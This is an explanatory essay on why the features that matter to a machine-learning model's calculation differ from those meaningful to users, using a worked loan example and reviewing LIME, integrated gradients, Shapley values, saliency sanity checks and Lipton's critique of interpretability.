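# Why the features that matter to a machine-learning model differ from the features that make sense to its users

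## What a feature is, and two ways it can matter

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to past cases to predict new ones. Lenders use such models to estimate who will default on a loan, and some county child-welfare offices use them to score reports of possible abuse. A model's features are the quantities it uses to make predictions. A feature can be as familiar as a person's income or as obscure as the brightness of one pixel in a photograph.

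When someone asks why a model gave an output, the usual answer names the features that counted most in the calculation. Those features often mean little to the person who asked. They may be rescaled or combined versions of familiar quantities, or patterns a neural network learned during training. The facts that person would accept as reasons may play no part in the calculation. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what an explanation should report when this happens, and much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of the word "matter".

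### From the form to the score

Take an invented applicant, Ines, who asks a bank for a loan. On the form she enters a yearly income of $41,000, a credit-card balance of $6,250 and her home region, the north. The bank's model puts her risk of default at 33%, the bank refuses anyone above 25%, and she gets a letter. (Three features is absurdly few for a real lender, but it keeps the arithmetic short.)

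The bank built its model from the records of earlier borrowers, each labeled "repaid" or "defaulted". *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026) describes the general procedure. Researchers choose a class of possible functions and a loss function, which measures how far a prediction falls from the true label. In training, a learning algorithm starts with some initial weights, the numbers that set how strongly each quantity counts, and changes them step by step to reduce the average loss. The researchers then test the result on cases they held back. Stein and Raidl call the resulting function the "prediction function", though most of the field calls it the model. They have neural networks in mind, but their account also fits the bank's simpler model.

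Before Ines's answers enter that model, the bank turns them into model-ready features, meaning features in the form the model receives.

The bank standardises her income by subtracting the average income of past borrowers ($52,000) and dividing by the standard deviation ($22,000), which measures how widely incomes spread around that average. The result is −0.5, or half a standard deviation below average. A few people owe enormous sums on their cards and would dominate the fit, so the bank takes the natural logarithm of card balances before standardising them. The logarithm of her $6,250 balance is 8.74. Past borrowers' log balances average 7.20 with a standard deviation of 1.10, and (8.74 − 7.20) / 1.10 gives 1.4. Her region is a word, which can't be multiplied by a weight, so the bank splits it into four yes/no columns, with a 1 under "region is north" and a 0 under each of the others.

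The model multiplies each of these values by its weight and adds up the products, starting from a fixed −2.0.

| On the form | Model-ready feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income, $41,000 | Standardised income | −0.5 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| Card balance, $6,250 | Standardised log balance | 1.4 | 0.5 | +0.7 |
| Region, north | Region is north | 1 | 0.2 | +0.2 |

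The total is −0.7. A standard formula turns that into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^0.7), or about 0.33.

The card balance made the largest contribution, 0.7. A feature attribution is a method that gives each feature a number like this for its share in one prediction. In a model that only multiplies and adds, the method can use the products as these numbers. When features interact, it needs a further rule. The best-known rule uses Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

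The bank could give Ines the explanation "standardised log balance, 0.7", which would be accurate but close to useless to her. The 0.7 is an amount of log-odds. To interpret it, she would have to raise e to the power 0.7, which gives about 2. This means her balance doubles the odds of default compared with a borrower whose log balance is exactly average. That borrower owes roughly $1,340, a figure she could not work out without the bank's averages. She would most like to know how small a balance would have got her the loan, which is about $2,600 with everything else unchanged. Anyone can calculate that in a minute, but only with the weights and averages as well as the 0.7.

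### Learned features and the people who read explanations

The bank might have trained a neural network instead. In a network, each unit (a "neuron") takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to it and passes the result on. Hidden layers sit between the input layer and the output, and during training their units come to respond to patterns that nobody named in advance, called learned features. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (2026), an introduction for beginners, gives a tidy example of a network that sorts images of humans, dogs and bears, with hidden neurons that detect hairiness, the number of legs and the kind of hand. The features in real networks may not be so easy to name, because training favors patterns that lower the loss, whether or not any language has a word for them.

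A large network's calculation can't be printed as a short column of products, so people usually rely on a post-hoc explanation, which is produced after training by a procedure separate from the model's own calculation. Many of these procedures are approximate. Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe one popular kind that fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour near a single case and presents the simple model's weights as the explanation.

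Whether a feature makes sense depends heavily on who reads the result. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) draws on models that the team built or explained in five fields, from heart surgery to satellite monitoring. It divides readers into developers, theorists, ethicists, decision makers and "impacted users". In this report, "end user" covers the last two groups, meaning people who act on a model's output, such as the bank's loan officer, and people who have to live with it, such as Ines. Decision makers know their own field but seldom know machine learning, and people in Ines's position often know neither.

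### Two senses of mattering

A feature can matter because the output depends on it. The card balance matters in this way, and the 0.7 measures how much. This report calls such a feature technically important, always relative to a stated measure, because a different measure may give a different ranking.

A feature can also matter because a particular user understands it and can connect it to the outcome or to something she might do. Such a feature is user-meaningful. Ines, for example, has not missed a rent payment in ten years, and to her that is the best evidence of how she treats a debt. The form had no box for it, so it contributed nothing to the prediction.

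American credit law reflects both senses, with some tension between them. The official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, requires a lender's reasons for refusing credit to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which is technical importance. In 2023 guidance the CFPB also described these notices as an educational tool that can help people understand a refusal and improve their credit or correct the lender's mistakes, which is the user's sense. Yet under the commentary the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so Ines's lender could apparently write only "credit-card balance".

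In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) hold that a reason explains only if it bears on what the hearer wanted to know and enables her to act in a more informed way. They would not count a bare reason as an explanation, and they compare "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" with a parent's "because I said so". The same sentence may therefore explain a refusal to the loan officer but not to Ines.

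### How the two senses come apart

The simplest problem is wording. Zytek and colleagues gave child-welfare screeners a risk score and the features behind it, including "role of child is sibling is FALSE". People had chosen the model's features by hand and put them into ordinary English, but the screeners still found some of them confusing. The phrase comes from a yes/no column like the one the bank made from Ines's region. This problem is also the easiest to fix, because a developer can reverse the conversion for display and print "region: north", or "$6,250" instead of 1.4.

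Better wording doesn't help when a feature's link to the outcome makes no sense to users. One screener saw that missing birth dates for two parents lowered a family's predicted risk, "which I can't imagine is protective". She understood the statement but not why it would be true. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the information scientist Solon Barocas distinguish inscrutable models, which defy understanding even when someone can inspect them, from nonintuitive ones, whose rules a person can follow but which rest on statistical relationships that defy intuition. They avoid the word "counterintuitive" because it describes a result that is the opposite of what one expected, whereas here people have no intuition about what to expect.

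Living in the north, for example, adds 0.2 to Ines's score. Perhaps northern employers are laying people off, or the bank's northern branches used to lend carelessly, or the region stands in for something the bank isn't legally allowed to consider. Ines can't tell which from the 0.2, because it would be the same in all three cases. She also can't dismiss the feature just because it looks odd. As Selbst and Barocas point out, people often value machine learning because it finds patterns they would not have thought of. Selbst and Barocas suggest looking beyond the model to the records of how its developers built it.

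A feature can also be at the wrong level of detail for its users. A doctor reading a scan thinks about tissue and shadows, so if an attribution assigns importance to several thousand separate pixels, she has to combine them into something she could discuss with a colleague. A learned feature may have no name for her to use. Features can also be too coarse. Zytek and colleagues worked with security analysts who looked for infected computers. Their model used summaries such as the number of failed requests a machine had made, but the analysts found the raw log more useful because they needed to investigate the specific web domains the machine had tried to reach.

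Some features also give the user nothing to act on. If the bank had counted "length of residence", Ines would have understood the phrase and might well have seen why it mattered (people who move often are harder to collect from), but she could only have waited. Liao and Varshney argue that users want "actionable understanding", meaning enough to serve their purpose in asking. Whether a feature is actionable also depends on who is asking. A loan officer who learns that low income drove the score can ask for newer payslips, but Ines can't change her region without moving house.

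The four problems often occur together. A learned feature in a large network may have no readable name, no evident link to default, and no counterpart in anything the applicant would recognise, and she may have no way to change it.

### Burrell's account of opacity

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article gives the most widely used account of why people cannot see how an algorithm reached its result. As Besold and Uckelman explain it, an algorithm is opaque when the person who receives its output rarely has "any concrete sense of how or why" it followed from the inputs, and may not fully know what the inputs were. Burrell traces this to three sources. Companies and states keep their algorithms secret, most people lack the specialist skill of reading code, and mathematical optimisation in many dimensions does not match the scale and style of human reasoning.

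The mismatch would remain even if the bank published everything about its model and Ines learned to read it. She could check the refusal by hand, because the model has only three features. The child-welfare model that Zytek and colleagues describe is also linear, but it uses over 400 features, and nobody can hold 400 products in mind at once, however plain the labels are. Training also sets all the weights together, so each takes the value that works best given the others. A person giving reasons picks out two or three considerations that would each count for something alone, but nothing in the loss function favours weights that can be read that way. The mismatch is greater in a deep network, because the inputs pass through many layers of learned features before they reach the output. Stein and Raidl add that even designers with full access to the training process may not understand how the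 network learned what it did.

Burrell separated the sources of opacity because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) restates it, different forms of opacity call for different remedies. Disclosure rules address secrecy but do little for a person who cannot read what the bank discloses. Besold and Uckelman think that systems that can explain themselves could reduce both the lack of skill and the mismatch of scale. That seems right for the lack of skill but is less clear for the mismatch, because an explanation short enough for a person to follow has to leave out most of what an optimiser with hundreds of features did, and somebody has to decide what to omit.

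Two later works complicate the scheme. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes from Burrell the idea that opacity can depend on the user as well as the system. Some systems are understandable in principle but not to a particular person in practice. The bank's statisticians can understand its model, for example, but Ines cannot. Other systems may be beyond anyone's understanding, including their developers'. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that the sources of opacity reinforce one another. A firm can use its model's technical difficulty as an excuse to withhold information that outsiders could understand, such as the objective it chose or the list of features. It may even choose an opaque system when a transparent one would have done nearly as well, so the mismatch of scale that a lender cites may be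 real but also the lender's own choice.

Burrell's scheme covers only some of the problems with features. It accounts well for the pixel and the nameless learned pattern. It accounts less well for the region, which Ines can see and understand without knowing why it should count. It does not cover her length of residence, which she can do nothing about, because she could know everything about it and still be refused.

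Writers on explanation have drawn different conclusions from this. Some hold that an explanation should report what the model computed as accurately as possible, even if the result is hard to read. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton objected in 2016 that "interpretability", though widely demanded, had no agreed meaning. Zytek and colleagues would start with the features, because they think a model is only as interpretable as its features. According to Tim Miller, whose survey of research on human explanation Liao and Varshney summarise, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else, and an explanation should answer that question with a few well-chosen causes. Those who take a sociotechnical view think that explanations fail because of the setting in which people use them, including the organisation around the model and what its staff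 know of earlier decisions, so a better list of features would not be enough.

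## The view that an explanation should report what the model computed

A model can give mostly right answers for reasons that nobody would accept. This is the main worry of people who think an explanation should above all be faithful, meaning that it accurately describes what the model computed. An explanation fitted to its readers' expectations leaves out the features that would surprise them, and such a feature is often the only visible sign that something has gone wrong.

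### Wolves in the snow

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies. They chose 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On another 60 photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The team showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had labeled a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. The team then showed them which parts of each photograph had counted most in the prediction and asked the same questions again.

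| | Before explanations | After explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues admit the sample is small, and they describe no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. A second look may have helped some students, though it seems unlikely to account for the whole increase from 12 to 25.

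If the students had instead seen an explanation designed to look right to people who know dogs, with the muzzle and ears highlighted, they would probably have found it easier to accept. The ten who trusted the classifier would have had no reason to stop trusting it.

The same team also found a problem that nobody had planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. It relied partly on the word "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On web pages about religion from elsewhere, the classifier scored only 57.3%, where guessing would get 50%. A second version, trained after someone had removed many such words by hand, scored 69.0% on the web pages. It scored only 88.6% on the held-back messages, so anyone choosing by test accuracy would have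 picked the first version.

American credit law rests on a similar argument. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace the lender's duty to give reasons to amendments of 1976, whose supporters expected lenders who had to explain themselves to discriminate less. That only works if the stated reason is the real one. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of her race and print "length of residence". (The CFPB withdrew its 2022 and 2023 guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty to give accurate reasons still stands.)

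### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues found the important parts of each photograph with a post-hoc method they call LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For a photograph it works like this:

1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and give each patch a switch that is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is greyed out.
2. Make thousands of copies with different patches greyed out at random.
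3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to "wolf".
4. Weight the copies so that those closest to the original count most.
5. Pick a small number of patches, say ten, and fit a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from their switches. The weights of this linear model are the explanation.

For a text, the switches stand for words. In either case, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the original model and π is the weighting from step 4. L measures how badly g matches f near the case being explained, and Ω penalises complexity. The formula explicitly trades faithfulness against readability. It does not guarantee that g matches f for cases further away, where f may behave quite differently.

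To check whether LIME's explanations were faithful, the researchers trained simple models that used at most ten words to classify any one product review, so they could see which words each model had used. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average.

### Integrated gradients

LIME needs only the model's outputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses a network's gradients, the rates at which its output changes as each feature changes slightly.

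The gradient at the input can be misleading. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a network with one feature, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the feature's value is 2, the gradient there is zero, so the only feature would get no credit for the output.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the real input in a straight line and collects the gradient along the way. Each feature's score is its average gradient times the distance it has moved:

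IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the one-feature example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output. A computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to get within 5% of the integral.

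When applied to a network that predicted what type of answer a question called for, the method gave mostly unsurprising results. For example, the network treated "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer. But it also treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which someone writing an explanation to please users would not have come up with.

### Shapley values

In the bank's original model, each feature's contribution did not depend on the other features. Suppose the bank switches to a model in which income and postcode interact. The new model predicts a 10% risk of default for a reference applicant, someone the bank would approve. Replacing only that applicant's income with Ines's raises the predicted risk to 20%, and replacing only the postcode with hers raises it to 14%. Replacing both raises it to 30%, which is over the bank's limit of 25%.

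Her risk is 20 points above the reference. Income alone accounts for 10 of these and postcode alone for 4, which leaves 6 that come only from the combination. The Shapley values divide the 20 points by averaging each feature's contribution over the two possible orders of adding the features.

| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income first | 20 − 10 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
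| Postcode first | 30 − 14 = 16 | 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

So income gets 13 and postcode gets 7, and together they make up the rise of 20. For any number of features n, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term f(S) is the prediction when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest keep their reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. With two features, this share is always one half, so income gets ½ × 10 + ½ × 16 = 13.

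The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. Its appeal lies in four axioms, or conditions that a fair division should meet:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that play exactly the same role get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the output gets zero.
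- Linearity: if the bank averages two models, each feature's score is the average of its scores in the two.

Given one prediction for each combination of features, like the four predictions above, only the Shapley value meets all four conditions. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) derive the same formula from slightly different conditions. One of these, consistency, requires that a feature's score not fall if the bank changes its model so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. Their version, SHAP, fills in the missing features with averages over other cases instead of the values of one reference applicant. The scores are usually estimated rather than calculated exactly, because ten features already have more than 3.6 million orders. One method of estimating them uses LIME's regression but weights the copies differently.

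Integrated gradients also satisfies conditions with the same names as these axioms, but it can give different scores because it uses the model's behaviour between the baseline and the input as well as at the endpoints. Sundararajan and colleagues take a function whose output is the smaller of two features, with a baseline of 0 for both and an input of 1 and 3. On the straight path the first feature is always the smaller, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Under the Shapley rule, neither feature changes the output until the other is also present, so each gets half. The team calls it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. They also offer a proof that integrated gradients is the only suitable method of its type, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have found counterexamples,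 and they offer four repaired sets of axioms. Critics of Shapley values also raise mathematical objections, chiefly about what the scores mean.

### Faithful or merely convincing

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They describe a system with an extra component trained on human-written explanations to generate reasons for the model's decisions. Those reasons may sound excellent without describing the model's computation at all, and the same doubt applies to language models' accounts of themselves. In the worst case they imagine, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for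 the model's real reasoning.

Those who hold that an explanation should report what the model computed argue that users' approval can't show that an explanation is faithful. To recognise a faithful explanation, a user would already have to know how the model reached its output, and then she would not need the explanation.

Better decisions by users don't show that an explanation reports what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking explanations and distrust the others, so they make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

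This argument also limits what the husky experiment can show. The students' answers are evidence that LIME's explanations were useful, but the evidence that LIME is faithful comes from the product reviews, where the researchers knew which words each model had used. Jacovi and Goldberg go a little too far in ruling out human judgement altogether, because someone who deliberately put snow in the training images can tell whether an explanation identifies it, though an ordinary user never has that knowledge.

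Human expectations can also affect technical tests. Some researchers score an attribution by how much of it falls inside a box a person has drawn around the object. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a network may use the surroundings too. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also gave weight to the leaf. The box test would give this attribution a lower score, even if the leaf had influenced the prediction.

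### Scrambling the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known demonstration that convincing explanations can be unfaithful. It examines saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels an attribution method scores highly. Its premise is that a map of what a network has learned should look different for a network that hasn't learned it.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the saliency maps at each stage. The second trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The network memorised the labels, with over 95% accuracy on the training set, but did no better than guessing on new images.

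Maps from plain gradients and from a method called Grad-CAM changed a great deal in both tests. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed when the team randomised the weights. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that outlines the shapes in an image. A doctor or engineer could have found such a map sensible and learned nothing about the network from it.

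The integrated gradients picture still showed the outline of a bird after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. However, the signs of the pixels, which show whether each one counted for or against the prediction, had changed almost at once. A statistical comparison that included the signs detected this change, but a person looking at the picture could easily have missed it.

The review *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as passing fully. The tests are still routinely used, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies the weight test to the maps of a new image model. But a map can depend on the network and still describe it badly, so passing is only a minimum requirement, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out.

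### Measuring faithfulness

To measure how well an explanation describes a model, researchers usually remove the features it ranks highest and see how far the model's output falls. Because the model needs a value for every feature, they have to replace each removed pixel with something. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) show that the choice of replacement can decide which explanation method scores best. They tested over 15 attribution methods on more than 2,000 photographs, changing only the replacement (black, average values or random noise, for example), and the ranking of the methods changed. They also proved that this can happen even with a linear model. Integrated gradients is among the best methods if the removed pixels are set to zero, while the plain gradient is among the best if random noise is added to them instead.

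No replacement they tried solved the problem. The replacements that removed the most information also produced images unlike anything in the training data, so the output might fall because the image is unusual rather than because an important pixel is missing. Sundararajan and colleagues had raised this concern in 2017, and it was one reason they turned to axioms. But checking the axioms can't replace measurement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods whose scores add up by design trivially pass a test of whether they add up. Splitting Ines's 20 points into 10 and 10 would also pass that test.

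Shanklin and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, with the meaning of "faithful." They compare eight published criteria and prove that any two of three common ones can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's score falls without the features that the explanation names. Sufficiency measures how well those features alone preserve the score. Infidelity compares the changes predicted from the attribution scores with the changes that occur.

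A lender's model might add a single penalty if an applicant has missed a payment, gone bankrupt, or both. For an applicant who has done both, an explanation that names only the missed payment does well on sufficiency, because the missed payment alone would trigger the penalty. It fails on comprehensiveness, because without the missed payment the bankruptcy would trigger the same penalty. Shanklin and colleagues don't regard either criterion as mistaken. Faithfulness is a form of accuracy, but a list of important features can be read as different claims about the model. Someone has to decide which claim is meant, based on the explanation's purpose.

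Ines's score of 13 for income, for example, is correct as her income's share of the 20 points, averaged over the two orders. But Ines might well read it as the number of points by which her risk would fall if she earned as much as the reference applicant. In fact, her risk would fall by 16 points, from 30% to 14%.

Shanklin and colleagues find the same difficulty in a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for choosing the reasons in refusal notices. The procedure lists the factors with the largest Shapley values. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but only when they occur together, while delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The first two factors each get a Shapley value of 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Correcting either omitted factor would have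 lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed one. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it.

Two other works test explanations by intervening on the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated margin, and if training has prepared the model for such changes. The second condition is meant to avoid the problem of strange inputs. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares SHAP scores for 116 learned features with the effects of adjusting those features directly. In the simpler, linear version of the experiment, the scores correlated weakly with how much a feature mattered (about 0.26), and their correlation with whether it raised or lowered the output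 was close to zero.

These results make it hard to call a method faithful without saying by which test, though they don't weaken the case for wanting faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg had already given up on strict faithfulness, which they call a "unicorn". An explanation is simpler than the model, so it must be wrong somewhere, and a determined critic can always find where. They want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, and to say for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is good enough to use.

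### What the view concedes

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and that description can be too long for anyone to take in. A faithful score can also mislead readers who think it shows that a feature is linked to the outcome, because a suppressor variable can have a high score without such a link.

People who hold this view reply that making an explanation readable is a separate task. Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to state whether they are evaluating faithfulness or plausibility and to use methods suited to each. A team could first establish what the model computed, then put it into plain words and test the wording on readers, without treating their approval as proof of accuracy.

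In practice the two tasks are hard to separate. LIME's user must first choose a set of readable parts, such as words or image patches, and that choice limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so no selection of patches can explain the prediction.

Even the explanation that the husky classifier relied on snow was a translation. The classifier's own features were numbers from an early layer of an image network that Google had already trained, and a strictly faithful report would have listed their weights. LIME translated these into patches of the photograph, and the students supplied the word "snow".

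## Lipton's objection that interpretability has no single meaning

The "I" in LIME stands for "interpretable". Ribeiro and colleagues used the word for models that a user can easily take in as text or pictures, such as a list of ten image patches. Other researchers used it for models that doctors would trust, or for models that might reveal causes. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, compared these uses and found that the word covered several different ideas. He concluded from the literature that the term had no clear meaning, rather than an agreed definition that nobody had written down, and that many claims about interpretable models only looked scientific.

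If Lipton is right, what the person asking wants to do with an explanation determines whether it should name the technically important features or the ones meaningful to users.

### What people want from an interpretable model

Anyone with a model's predictions and the correct labels can calculate a test score such as accuracy, even if the model is opaque. Lipton infers that a hospital or bank that also asks for an interpretation must want something the score leaves out. He argues that people ask for interpretations when the training objective fails to capture the real consequences of using the model. For example, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but nobody knows how to write ethics or legality as a function for a computer to optimise.

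Lipton finds five aims of this kind in the literature. Trust is the vaguest. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, a good test score should be enough. If it means feeling at ease, an explanation might produce that feeling and do nothing else. Trust can also mean willingness to hand over control, which makes it important to know which cases the model gets wrong. Relying on a model that errs only where people also err makes the results no worse, but a model that fails on cases people find easy still needs supervision.

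Other researchers hope that a model's associations, like the one between smoking and lung cancer, will point to causes. But training rewards any association that improves prediction, even when an unmeasured factor causes both of the associated variables.

Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change, including changes the model itself causes. Lipton's example is a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. In the records, those patients had died less often because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would lose the treatment that had made them low-risk. A similar problem arises in lending, where a borrower can improve the debt ratio that FICO counts in its credit scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount.

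A model can also give useful information beyond its prediction. Lipton compares a model that gives only a prediction to an adviser who names one conference when a PhD student asks where to publish. A diagnosis model might help a doctor more by showing her similar past cases, even if those cases reveal nothing about how the model works.

His last aim is fair and ethical decisions. An accuracy score doesn't show whether a model that predicts reoffending discriminates by race. European rules, new when Lipton wrote, also suggested that people should be able to contest an algorithm's decision. He concludes that a useful explanation would have to make claims that the person could prove false, and offer a way to change the decision if she did. "Credit-card balance, $6,250" meets the first requirement because Ines can check it against her statement, which she can't do with "standardised log balance,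 0.7".

The five aims require different features. Ines needs a figure she can check, while someone looking for causes needs to know what the feature represents in the world. The doctor who has similar cases to consult may not need a list of features.

### Three kinds of transparency

Lipton next asks what property of a model could make it interpretable. He separates transparency, which concerns how the model works, from post-hoc explanation. He calls this division useful rather than absolute, but others have adopted it, and *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) cites him for the field's two paradigms.

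A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time. Ines could do this with the bank's three features. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton thinks human capacity is so limited that the exact threshold hardly matters. A linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep decision tree, is therefore less transparent in this sense than a small neural network. No one could simulate the largest current models. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* notes that their weights take up terabytes, and doubts that anyone could summarise their behaviour in a paragraph.

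A model is decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. For example, one step in a decision tree might read "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton points out that this definition rules out models with anonymous or heavily engineered features, even if their arithmetic is simple.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. They have no such guarantee for deep networks. The guarantee could reassure a bank that retrains its model automatically, but Ines would learn nothing from it about why she was refused.

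Humans have none of these three properties. A loan officer can't trace how his own brain works, so people who call human decisions interpretable must mean that humans can explain themselves afterwards. Lipton lists four kinds of post-hoc explanation for models: text, visualisations of what a network has learned, local explanations such as saliency maps and LIME, and comparisons to similar examples ("this tumour looks like these others").

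### The linear model with a thousand features

Researchers often recommend linear models over deep networks because linear models are "interpretable". Lipton's main reply is that a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to perform as well as a deep network, which tends to work on raw or lightly processed inputs. The linear model then keeps its algorithmic transparency but is no longer decomposable, because nobody can say what its inputs mean.

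His evidence comes from a study he wrote with Kale and Wetzel, *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs* (2016). They used records of 10,401 stays in a children's intensive care unit to predict 128 diagnoses from 13 measurements, such as heart rate and blood glucose. They compared logistic regression, the kind of model Ines's bank first used, with two kinds of neural network, including a recurrent network, which processes the readings hour by hour.

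The linear model received either hourly readings or 1,040 features that the team engineered from them. These included each measurement's 25th percentile and the slope of a line fitted to its readings, over the whole stay and three shorter periods. The score below is the chance that a model ranks a diagnosis a patient has above one that a patient doesn't have, with all patients and diagnoses pooled.

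| Model | Inputs | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guessing from how common each diagnosis is | None | 0.713 |
| Logistic regression | Hourly readings, with markers for missing ones | 0.824 |
| Logistic regression | 1,040 engineered features | 0.847 |
| Ordinary neural network | 1,040 engineered features | 0.867 |
| Recurrent network | Hourly readings, with markers for missing ones | 0.873 |

The ranking fits Lipton's argument, but the engineered features closed slightly less than half the gap between the linear model and the recurrent network. A hospital that valued a linear model might reasonably accept the lower score.

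The linear model was also hard to read before anyone engineered its features. Its hourly version had 936 inputs, with a separate weight for a child's heart rate in each of 36 hours. A nurse would probably find an engineered feature like "highest heart rate in the last 12 hours" more useful than 36 weights. Other engineered features are much worse, such as the standard deviation of a sequence of ones and zeros that marks missing readings. It is highest when exactly half the readings are missing. Yet Lipton and colleagues say they kept the missing-data features as simple and intuitive as they could. Engineering can make a feature more or less meaningful to users, and Lipton's argument applies only when it makes the feature less meaningful.

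### Are raw inputs meaningful?

The other half of the argument is that a deep network's inputs are at least "intuitively meaningful". In the hospital study, the team had already turned those inputs into model-ready features by averaging readings within each hour, correcting some for age and gender, and rescaling everything to run from 0 to 1. For the best-scoring network, they also entered every missing reading as 0, so a missing heart rate had the same value as one at the bottom of the rescaled range. The two differed only in a second column.

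A recurrent network given only those second columns, which mark missing readings, scored 0.841, higher than logistic regression scored with the actual readings. The staff's choice of tests was a strong clue to what was wrong with the child. As Lipton and colleagues point out, doctors also use this clue when they read a colleague's notes, so it means something to them. But it describes the hospital's habits as much as the patient, and the prediction could fail if those habits changed, as in the asthma case.

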